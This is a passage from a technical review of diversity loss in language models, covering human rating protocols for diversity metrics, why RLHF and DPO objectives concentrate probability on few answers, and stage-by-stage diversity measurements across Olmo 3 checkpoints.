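In a pilot, the researchers found that raters gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but poor. They therefore had each rater first score the quality of one response, then told the rater to ignore quality when judging diversity. The same problem may have affected *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), in which people rated sets of five stories on 30 prompts. One training method did worse on the human diversity ratings than on the automatic score, and the paper suggests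 that the method's weaker stories pulled the ratings down.

Researchers still use these test sets, but they don't suit every metric. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tests a measure based on how unlikely each response is under a base model. In one subset, the low-diversity sets are paraphrases of a single dramatic ending, which is less likely under the model than ordinary varied endings are. Such a measure can therefore rate a set as diverse when it only repeats one unusual idea.

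### Meaning and form in chatbot answers

Those tests used one-sentence answers. Qiu and colleagues studied longer ones, using 90 pairs of answers from INFINITY-CHAT, a collection of real open-ended prompts that Jiang and colleagues published. They edited some answers to vary the layout while keeping the content. Eight people took part, and three rated each pair in each of two rounds. In the first round, they rated overall similarity from 1 to 5. A day later, they rated similarity of meaning and of form separately.

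Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with judged similarity of meaning. Its correlation with judged similarity of form, 0.140, was not significant. Sentence matching, using the same embedding model, had a higher correlation with judged similarity of meaning, 0.606. This measure finds each sentence's closest match in the other answer, averages the similarities in each direction to get P and R, and combines them as 2PR/(P + R). The best predictor of judged similarity of form was whether both answers used lists or neither did, with a correlation of 0.590.

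In one pair, both answers explained what a linear graph is. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but human judges rated their similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. One was a long article with headings, and the other was a short explanation whose definition contradicted its example.

Sentence matching probably does better than whole-answer embeddings, but this is not certain. With 90 pairs, the rough 95% confidence intervals are 0.23 to 0.57 for whole-answer embeddings and 0.46 to 0.72 for sentence matching.

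The raters' own disagreement also limits how high these correlations can go. Krippendorff's α measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.606 for form, 0.373 for overall similarity and only 0.329 for meaning. If α is taken as the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of about

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

For three raters judging meaning, reliability is 0.60, so even a perfect metric would be expected to correlate with their ratings at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.60. Sentence matching, with a correlation of 0.606, is therefore closer to the limit than it appears, while whole-answer embeddings are still well below it.

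Overall ratings depended more on meaning than on form, but form had a separate effect. The partial correlation with overall similarity was 0.714 for meaning, with form held constant, and 0.326 for form, with meaning held constant. Qiu and colleagues also gave three pairs with different content the same kinds of headings, bullet points, openings and closings. People rated two of these pairs slightly more similar overall than ordinary pairs with low embedding similarity, and rated the third the same as the ordinary pairs. Three pairs are too few to show how much a shared layout misleads raters.

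Embeddings agreed more closely with Jain and colleagues' human labels, with a correlation of 0.80 across task types. Those tasks ranged from factual questions to stories, and a wider range usually makes a metric look better. The correlation was 0.66 for creative writing alone, but 0.82 for prompts with several correct answers.

### Stories compared in threes

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that earlier evidence of sameness among models had no human answers as a baseline. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, provide such a baseline for stories. They chose 44 prompts from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, each with two stories by different people. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, which made copying unlikely. Ten models also wrote two stories per prompt. Raters read a reference story and chose which of two other stories had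 the more similar narrative.

One rater in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 such triplets, which included stories by people and by six of the models. The researchers then tested three automatic methods on the same triplets. The first used GPT-5 as a judge. The second compared embeddings of the themes, actions and outcomes that GPT-5 had extracted from each story. The third used a small model trained on synthetic judgements.

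| Reference by | Candidates by | Triplets | Raters agree with each other | GPT-5 agrees with raters | Embeddings | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person, model | 11 | 100% | 82% | 82% | 73% |
| Person | Two different models | 11 | 73% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Model | Person, same model | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model | Person, different model | 28 | 89% | 91% | 88% | 91% |
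| Model | Same model, different model | 18 | 89% | 83% | 89% | 83% |
| Model | Two other models | 25 | 76% | 68% | 80% | 64% |
| All | | 100 | 86% | 81% | 82% | 77% |

A method that matched the raters whenever they agreed would score 93% overall, because it would still match one of them whenever they disagreed. The embedding method averaged a respectable 82%, but it did no better than chance when the reference was human and both candidates came from models.

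The main finding depends on easier comparisons, in which one candidate story is by a human and the other is by a model. When the reference was a model's story, raters chose a different model's story over a human one 91% of the time. D K and Hatzel then used the embedding method on 53,240 triplets. For most models, the method chose the candidate from the same model as the reference 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference was by a human, it chose the human candidate only 31% of the time.

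A result below 50% is what one would expect if models write average stories. Suppose four human stories lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and a model's story lies at the centre. Each human story is 0.71 from the model's story but at least 1 from the other human stories. The human figure also depends on which models the human stories are compared with, so it does not measure human diversity alone. With GPT-5 as judge and only its most confident verdicts counted, the figure was 7% against large commercial models and 50% against small OLMo models.

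### Where people disagree about quality

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 ratings on INFINITY-CHAT prompts to study disagreement about quality. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people scored each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people chose the better answer in each of ten pairs. With 25 scores per answer, researchers can distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half dislike, even if both average 3.

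Jiang and colleagues compared average human scores with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The language models' scores were based on how predictable each answer was to the model. All three kinds of score matched the human scores less closely on answers of similar quality and on answers that raters disagreed about.

The correlations don't fully support that conclusion, because correlation falls whenever the answers differ less in quality. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a judge adds random errors of the same size. The judge's correlation with true quality is 0.71. Among answers whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, the same judge's correlation is 0.29, even though the judge is just as accurate. Selecting answers that divide people has a similar effect, because their average ratings tend to fall near the middle of the scale.

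A fairer test would split the 25 raters into two groups and measure how well one group's average rating predicts the other's on the same answers. If the groups predict each other well but the reward model predicts their ratings poorly, the reward model is the problem. Until someone runs that test, evaluators should avoid using small differences in reward to decide which of several decent answers count towards effective diversity.

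### A rating protocol

1. Choose items from the whole range of the metric's scores, with extra items near any threshold. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, checked a program that flags which story features a prompt already determines. Against 420 human labels, its F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) was 0.813, but its accuracy near the threshold was only 62%. One person, the author, supplied all the labels, so the study could not measure agreement between raters.

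2. Run a small pilot to estimate α, then use the reliability formula to set the number of raters. With the agreement that Qiu and colleagues found, three raters give a reliability of 0.82 for form, but meaning needs eight to reach 0.80. For ratings of whole sets, Tevet and Berant found that results became stable at 200 sets with ten ratings each.

3. Hide which policy wrote each answer, the metric's score and the expected result. Remove model names and other identifying text from all answers by the same rule.

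4. Randomise the order of the items, the answers within a set and the side on which each policy appears. Repeat a few pairs with the sides swapped, at least a dozen items later. In Qiu and colleagues' study, no repeated rating moved by more than one point.

5. Ask for overall similarity first, then ask about meaning and form on another day, and give out the second set of instructions only then. Define each question with examples. Collect quality ratings separately, and show no more than ten answers in a set.

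6. Include a few pairs of identical answers to catch inattentive raters, and decide in advance which raters to exclude.

7. Report agreement for each question and each type of item. Krippendorff's α suits rating scales and works when each person rates only some of the items. For a choice between two options, correct for chance. If both options are equally common, 86% agreement becomes (0.86 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.72.

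D K and Hatzel paid each rater $1.30 per triplet for about four minutes' work. At that rate, 200 triplets with eight raters each would cost $2,080. An evaluator can use a model judge to rate a larger sample after first checking it against people on the same task. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), model ratings of diversity were 80.6% accurate against those of expert annotators.

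### When raters and metrics disagree

The evaluator should first check whether the raters agree. If they don't, a low correlation between the metric and their ratings may reflect noise in the ratings, and adding raters or clarifying the question will show whether the metric is the problem. If the raters fall into two stable groups, the evaluator should report both views instead of an average that neither group holds.

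If the raters agree with one another but not with the metric, the next step is to read the items where their scores differ most from the metric's. Pairs with a high similarity score that people rate as different often share a topic but make different points, so sentence matching or sorting the answers by idea may work better. When a set has a high diversity score but people rate it as uniform, the answers may differ only in wording, or their poor quality may have lowered the ratings. Repeating the comparison on answers of equal quality distinguishes between these explanations.

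A human rater who sees ten answers cannot tell that one idea makes up 40% of a policy's output and another idea 60%, or that a thousand users are receiving the same suggestion. To measure this repetition, the evaluator should have people decide which answers express the same idea and use a program to count them.

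## Why preference optimisation concentrates probability on few answers

Measurements can show that a policy's answers have narrowed, but not why. The objective of preference optimisation is partly responsible, because even a policy that met it perfectly would often put most of its probability on a few answers. The preference data and the training process can narrow the answers further.

### The policy that RLHF aims for

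For one prompt, the penalised reward that RLHF maximises is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and E is the average over answers drawn from π. The KL term is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same answers, so the two terms combine into one:

J(π) = −β · E[ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))]

Dividing π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) by its sum over all answers, Z, gives a probability distribution:

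π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends viewing RLHF as matching a target distribution.

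Z cancels when comparing two answers:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

DPO has the same target. It solves the formula for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of preference data. In this model, raters choose a over b with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))). The model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences.

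### Two answers at different values of β

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and one has a reward 0.5 higher. In the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means that 62% of raters prefer the higher-reward answer. After optimisation with β = 1, that answer is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as the other, which matches the raters' split of about 62 to 38. With β = 0.1, it is e^5 ≈ 148 times as likely, a split of about 99.3 to 0.7, which is much more uneven than the raters' preferences.

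If the rewards are equal, the exponential term is 1 and the reference model's split between the answers is unchanged, so an 80 to 20 split stays 80 to 20 at every β.

| β | Equal start, first answer scores 0.5 more | 80–20 start, equal rewards | 80–20 start, rarer answer scores 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62–38 | 80–20 | 71–29 |
| 0.36 | 80–20 | 80–20 | 50–50 |
| 0.1 | 99.3–0.7 | 80–20 | 2.6–97.4 |

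In the last column, lowering β first makes the two answers' probabilities more even, then concentrates probability on the answer that was initially rarer. The two are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log reference probability, here 0.5/ln 4 = 0.36. Preference optimisation can therefore increase diversity when the better answer starts out rare and β is moderate.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the β values of two studies are comparable only if their rewards have the same scale.

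Most prompts also have bad answers. Suppose the reference model gives a common good answer 40% of the time, a rare good answer 10% and wrong answers 50%, and the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.1, the target gives the two good answers almost 80% and 20%. The rare answer doubles in probability only because the wrong answers lose nearly all of theirs, and it is still a quarter as likely as the common one.

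*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a target of this form is also the policy closest to the reference model among all policies with at least the same average reward. The closest policy need not be the most diverse. For example, a 50–50 split between the two good answers would be as good as 80–20 and more varied, but it would incur a larger penalty.

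### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that if 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% another, the policy should give the answers in that proportion. The RLHF target instead multiplies the raters' split by the reference model's. At β = 1, if the reference model splits 80–20 and the raters split 60–40, the target split is 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.2 × 0.4, or about 86–14.

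A very uneven reference model can outweigh the raters' preferences. If it gives one answer 99% probability and another 1%, and 80% of raters prefer the rare one, the target at β = 1 still gives the common answer 96%. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a preference practically disappears from the output. A perfect reward model does not prevent this, because the imbalance comes from the reference model.

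The researchers measured how uneven real reference models are by drawing pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculating how each model divided its probability within each pair. The shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that response length causes this, because every extra token lowers the probability of a response. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 200-token answer is 2^100 times as likely as a 300-token one.

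These pair comparisons are weak evidence about ideas, because even when the policy expresses an idea often, the idea's probability can be spread over a vast number of long texts. To test whether the policy has lost an idea, an evaluator would need to add up the probabilities of all those texts or estimate the sum from samples.

Matching the raters makes sense for matters of taste or opinion, but not for factual questions that some raters get wrong.

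### A target with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings often specify a target distribution with a single peak, rather than one that gives every high-reward answer a high probability. Even perfect training would then produce a narrow policy. The target has a single peak when β is small and rewards differ, or when rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favours one answer.

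In their example of the first case, the rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. The higher-reward answer becomes e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as another answer with the same probability under the reference model.

A small error in the reward model can make a good answer very unlikely. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores one 0.05 higher. At β = 0.01, the value Pan and colleagues used for their RLHF models, the target distribution splits probability between the two answers 99.3 to 0.7.

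When answers have equal rewards, by contrast, the target keeps the reference model's relative probabilities, including any imbalance. If the reference model gives ten correct answers 5% each, the target keeps all ten equally likely, so "designed to mode collapse" is too strong a description of this case.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a set format, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. When the researchers adjusted the rewards so that the target distribution gave 1 and 2 equal probability, many runs kept both.

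Changing the target helped in the adjusted runs, but the original target does not fully explain the concentration in the ordinary runs. With equal rewards, that target preserves the starting model's ratio between 1 and 2, so the less common number should have kept its original share. The runs that settled on 2 even reversed the starting model's preference. Something in the training process must have added to the concentration.

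### Raters' preference for typical text

The preference data may also favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper better known for its prompting method, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

r(y) = true quality of y + α · ln π_ref(y)

plus a noise term, where α is the strength of the bias. Inserting this into the formula for the target gives

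π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β)

When several answers are equally good, the bias sharpens the reference distribution among them, much as a lower temperature would. With α = β, the exponent is 2, so an 80–20 split between two such answers becomes 0.64 to 0.04, or about 94–6 after normalising. Without the bias, the split would stay at 80–20.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more predictable response tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure predictability and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, with a margin of error of 0.07 for both.

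The responses in each pair are equally correct but may differ in quality. A predictable response may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to call it more helpful. Part of the estimated bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing.

The estimates also don't show how strongly the bias sharpens a trained policy. The test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. If the training reward had the same scale as the ratings, the exponent at β = 0.1 would be about 1.03, whereas inserting 0.57 directly would give 6.7. The study gives good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that this is a main cause of diversity collapse.

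### DPO's uneven gradients

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is

loss = −ln σ(β · ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β · ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how steeply the loss changes with each probability. The slope for the preferred answer, divided by the slope for the rejected one, has the size π(l)/π(w). In an example from *AdaDPO* (2026), the preferred answer has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 2%, so the slope is five times as steep for the rejected answer. *SGDPO* (2025) adds that the imbalance grows during training, as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less so.

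This does not mean that the rejected answer loses five times as much probability as the preferred one gains, because training adjusts a language model's internal scores, which the model then converts into probabilities. In a simplified case with one independent score per answer, a DPO step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score by the same small amount, δ. The probabilities then change as follows.

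| Starting probabilities | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred 10%, rejected 2% | +0.092δ | −0.022δ | −0.070δ |
| Preferred 2%, rejected 10% | +0.022δ | −0.092δ | +0.070δ |

When the preferred answer is already the more likely of the two, most of the probability it gains comes from answers that the raters never compared. When it is the less likely one, those other answers gain probability instead. DPO therefore tends to concentrate probability when raters mostly prefer answers that are already common, as they would under typicality bias.

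Limited data can cause a more direct collapse. If one answer beats another in every comparison in the dataset, the loss keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches 0, whatever the value of β. Many datasets have only one comparison per pair, so a narrow preference looks the same as a unanimous one.

The evidence that uneven gradients reduce diversity is mostly indirect. Ma and colleagues link uneven gradients mainly to DPO's sensitivity to poor data and its tendency to overrate unfamiliar responses. In their simulation with 100 possible responses, DPO and reinforcement learning behaved similarly when the training pairs came from the model's own output distribution. Any effect of uneven gradients should therefore be largest when the pairs come from other models or people.

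### What finite training adds

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, every correct answer is more likely under the target distribution than under the reference model. A model that matched the target would therefore have a higher chance of at least one success in k attempts, for every k. Dymetman cites studies in which training improved success on single attempts, but success over many attempts sometimes fell below the base model's. Matching the target would not cause this drop, so the training process must be at least partly responsible.

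One cause is that a policy gradient, the usual method in reinforcement learning, reinforces the answers the policy happens to sample. A common answer appears more often than a rare one, so it receives more reinforcement even if both earn the same reward. For a model with one score per answer, the average update to answer i's score is proportional to

p_i · (r_i − average reward)

In the example with good answers at 40% and 10%, the average reward is 0.5. The first update is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the 40% answer and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the 10% answer, so the gap between them widens. The table shows the effect of repeating the average update in very small steps, without a penalty, until only 1% of answers are wrong.

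| | Common good answer | Rare good answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 80% | 20% | Under 0.01% |
| Policy gradient, no penalty | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The rare good answer ends with less than a third of its original probability, even though it is always correct and the calculation excludes sampling noise. Real training uses small samples. An answer with a probability of 10% is missing from 43% of batches of eight attempts and gets no direct reinforcement from those batches.

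Without a penalty, the objective does nothing to restore lost diversity. Dymetman notes that a policy which always gives one correct answer has the same expected reward as one that keeps the full range of correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure.

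That opposing force can be very weak. If equal rewards and an 80–20 start have drifted to 99–1, the penalty gives the rare answer an advantage over the common one of

β · (ln(99/1) − ln(80/20)) = 3.2β

At β = 0.001 this is 0.003, compared with a difference of 1 between right and wrong answers. Random variation between batches could easily hide it. This may be why most of the runs with the numbers 1 and 2 lost one of them.

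An evaluator can use the same calculation as a test by taking two short answers, multiplying β by the change in the log of their probability ratio, and comparing the result with the actual reward gap. If the result is larger, training has favoured the likelier answer more than the target does.

A model may also be unable to represent the target distribution. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies on a problem with five answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the original proportions among the correct answers. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. For β below about 0.064, the concentrated policy has the higher penalised reward. If a network can only gain accuracy by losing variety, lowering β favours the more accurate, less varied policy.

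Training on the model's own outputs adds a feedback loop, because as the outputs become less varied, so does the next batch of training data. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO reduced the variety of invented people in their persona task more when the model generated new training responses as it learned than when the responses came from a fixed set.

These pressures do not always reduce diversity by much. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the base model's average diversity in meaning.

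### Is the direction of the KL penalty to blame?

A common explanation for this concentration is the form of the penalty. The penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's own answers, so a policy can drop an answer entirely and incur only a limited penalty. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers and becomes infinite if the policy drops one of them. Researchers therefore often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

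GX-Chen and colleagues show that switching the penalty to forward KL does not guarantee diversity. The target changes to

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. With equal rewards, the 80–20 split still stays at 80–20. With an equal start and a reward gap of 0.5, the results are as follows.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
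|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62–38 | 62–38 |
| 0.1 | 99.3–0.7 | 91–9 |
| 0.001 | Practically 100–0 | 99.9–0.1 |

The forward penalty keeps more probability on the weaker answer, which helps at moderate β, but at low β it also produces a target with a single peak. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, neither penalty reliably preserved both numbers without the adjusted rewards.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence between the policy and its target distribution, which can favour covering only part of the target when the model can't match it exactly. This claim concerns the direction of the KL divergence from the target, not the penalty towards the reference model.

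Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each proof. The target distribution contained only correct proofs, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. They varied the distance measure used to match the model to this target, from forward KL to reverse KL. Settings near forward KL gave the best chance of at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, while settings near reverse KL gave the best chance in one attempt. The choice of KL direction therefore affects diversity in a real model.

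GX-Chen and colleagues prove that reversing the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF produces updates that do not, in general, minimise the forward KL to any fixed target.

Minimising forward KL cannot give a model variety that the target distribution lacks. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL to its training examples, yet the Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity at that stage, while learning from two teacher models. Olmo 3's later reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so the penalty's direction cannot explain any narrowing during that later stage.

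### Which explanations hold with perfect preference data

Perfect preference data would come from raters without typicality bias and include enough comparisons to determine every answer's reward exactly.

| Explanation | Does it predict collapse with perfect preference data? |
|---|---|
| Preference collapse | Yes, if the reference model is very uneven |
| Target with a single peak | Yes, if β is small compared with real reward gaps or the reference model strongly favours one good answer |
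| Typicality bias | No, because α is 0 and the exponent is 1 |
| DPO's uneven gradients | Not if training reaches the optimum, which is the same as RLHF's, but they could still matter if it stops early |
| Policy gradient reinforcing what it samples | Yes, if the penalty is absent or too weak |

Zhang and colleagues write that typicality bias can cause collapse even with a perfect reward model, meaning one that reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, including the bias. Removing the bias from the data would remove this cause, but a low β would still amplify every real difference in reward, and policy-gradient training could still eliminate rare answers that are as good as the common ones.

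## At which training stage diversity is lost, and how much of the loss is real

Every stage of post-training can reduce the diversity of a model's answers. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant shows only the combined effect. To separate the effects of the stages, an evaluator has to test the checkpoint (the saved model) from the end of each stage on the same prompts with the same settings. Early researchers rarely had those checkpoints and disagreed about which stage caused the loss.

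### The dispute of 2022 and 2023

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post by a researcher writing as janus, compared davinci, an early GPT-3 model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The post linked this to RLHF. OpenAI had said little about how it trained the model, and it later emerged that it had used supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples instead.

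A reply from the AI company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it did not collapse to 97. Across four prompts, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than that of the two trained models. The reply also suggested that supervised fine-tuning might reduce diversity more than RLHF, because it normally lacks the KL penalty that RLHF uses to keep the policy near its reference model.

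The evidence on both sides was thin. The reply used a handful of prompts, and OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only some of the tokens. Commenters also pointed out that the reply's first version wrongly used davinci as the base model, when the two later models came from code-davinci-002.

One commenter objected to using next-token entropy as the measure. In that person's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote the same sentimental verse whatever the request, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms. Next-token entropy would not reveal this kind of repetition, because a model can have many choices at every word and still end every story with a wedding party. The researchers had tried comparing embeddings, but gave up because similar completions came out far apart. The reply's examples show that supervised fine-tuning can collapse a model's answers on some prompts without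 any RLHF, but they are too few to show which stage usually removes more diversity.

### Comparing one stage with the next

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied RLHF with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. When each model summarized the same post 16 times, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from the model before RLHF. NLI diversity did not differ meaningfully between the two. OPT models of five sizes showed the same trends.

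They also tested whether the reward model alone could explain the result. Best-of-16 sampling draws 16 summaries from the supervised policy and keeps the summary with the highest reward, without changing the policy. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary supervised ones, while RLHF summaries were somewhat less varied. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain the result, so the RLHF training itself must contribute.

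A stronger KL penalty lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but it also lowered diversity per prompt. The drop in diversity is hard to reconcile with the theory of the RLHF objective, in which a larger penalty weight β keeps the policy closer to its reference model.

The study did not measure the base model's diversity, so it cannot show how much supervised fine-tuning had already removed. In an initial test on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the stages. They suspected that their measures were better suited to short texts and that the RLHF model's longer answers confounded the comparison.

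In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured diversity at each step of a controlled pipeline. They measured the diversity of a model's token predictions separately from the diversity of the texts it generates, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently. This may explain part of the earlier dispute, because one side measured token predictions while the other read generated poems. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the study attributes the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step.

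For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) traced the loss of diversity to supervised fine-tuning. Pass@1 rose during this stage while pass@k fell rapidly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k.

### Conceptual diversity

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, the study behind the Kempner Institute's article, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked whether a model can stand in for a population of people who think differently from one another. They tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair containing a less aligned and a more aligned version of the same model. To simulate different people, they put a persona or some unrelated text before the question, or raised the temperature.

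In one task, 150 simulated people each named a colour for 199 words, twice per word. The score for a word is

d = average over people of |difference between the person's two colours − average difference between people| / √2

People scored 15.82 on average, and no model came close. In a regression, alignment lowered the score by 0.495, about 3% of the human average.

The score is meant to detect stable differences between individuals, but random noise can raise it too. Suppose everyone picks at random between two colours 40 units apart. A person's two choices then differ by 0 or 40, and the choices of different people differ by 20 on average. The difference between each person's two choices is therefore 20 units from that average, and d is 14.1, although everyone follows the same rule. This may be why unrelated and scrambled text raised the models' scores more than personas did.

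The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering model then estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians, but most models were no more diverse for politicians than for animals. Alignment lowered the models' probability by 0.079 overall, although the Gemma pair was an exception, as it was in some of the colour tests.

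Some of the pairs are not successive checkpoints. Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral, for example, are separate fine-tunes of one base model by different developers, so they also differ in their supervised data. The study is good evidence that more aligned models tend to be less diverse, but weaker evidence that preference optimisation is the cause.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers released the model from each stage of training, along with the data, so Karouzos and colleagues could follow three lines of training from one base model.

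| Line | Checkpoints | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | Text prediction only |
| Think | 3 | Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1; DPO on about 200,000 pairs; reinforcement learning |
| Instruct | 3 | Supervised fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from several sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1; DPO on about 260,000 pairs; reinforcement learning |
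| RL-Zero | 6 | Reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mix |

The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and contested opinions. The researchers scored every checkpoint with EAD, mean embedding distance, NLI diversity (except on code) and the Vendi Score. For each stage they report the change in mean embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's score:

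stage change = (score after the stage − score before it) / base model's score

The table gives the average and nine of the tasks. XSum consists of news articles to summarise, MATH-Geometry of competition problems, and IFEval of instructions with checkable constraints.

| Task | Think: supervised | DPO | RL | Kept | Instruct: supervised | DPO | RL | Kept | RL-Zero: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
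| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 | 93 |
| XSum | −80 | −6 | +6 | 20 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18 | 94 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | −70 | −8 | +11 | 33 | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26 | 71 |
| GSM8K | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 | 95 |
| MATH-Geometry | −46 | +3 | +4 | 62 | −9 | −42 | +2 | 51 | 92 |
| HumanEval | −73 | −7 | +9 | 28 | −73 | −4 | 0 | 23 | 105 |
| IFEval | −45 | −7 | +9 | 56 | −51 | −5 | 0 | 44 | 92 |
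| PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 | 95 |
| TruthfulQA | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21 | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33 | 99 |
| WritingPrompts | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 | 100 |

In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning caused by far the largest loss of diversity on every task. The loss was more evenly divided between stages in the Instruct line, where DPO removed more diversity than supervised fine-tuning on news summaries and several reasoning tasks.

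The figure of −38 for Instruct needs care, because its training started from the Think line's supervised checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Over the full training sequence, average diversity fell from 100 to 38 after the first round of supervised fine-tuning, rose to 62 after the second, then fell to 39 after DPO and 34 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on one dataset therefore cut diversity sharply, and further training on another partly restored it. However, the second round reduced diversity slightly further on IFEval and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users.

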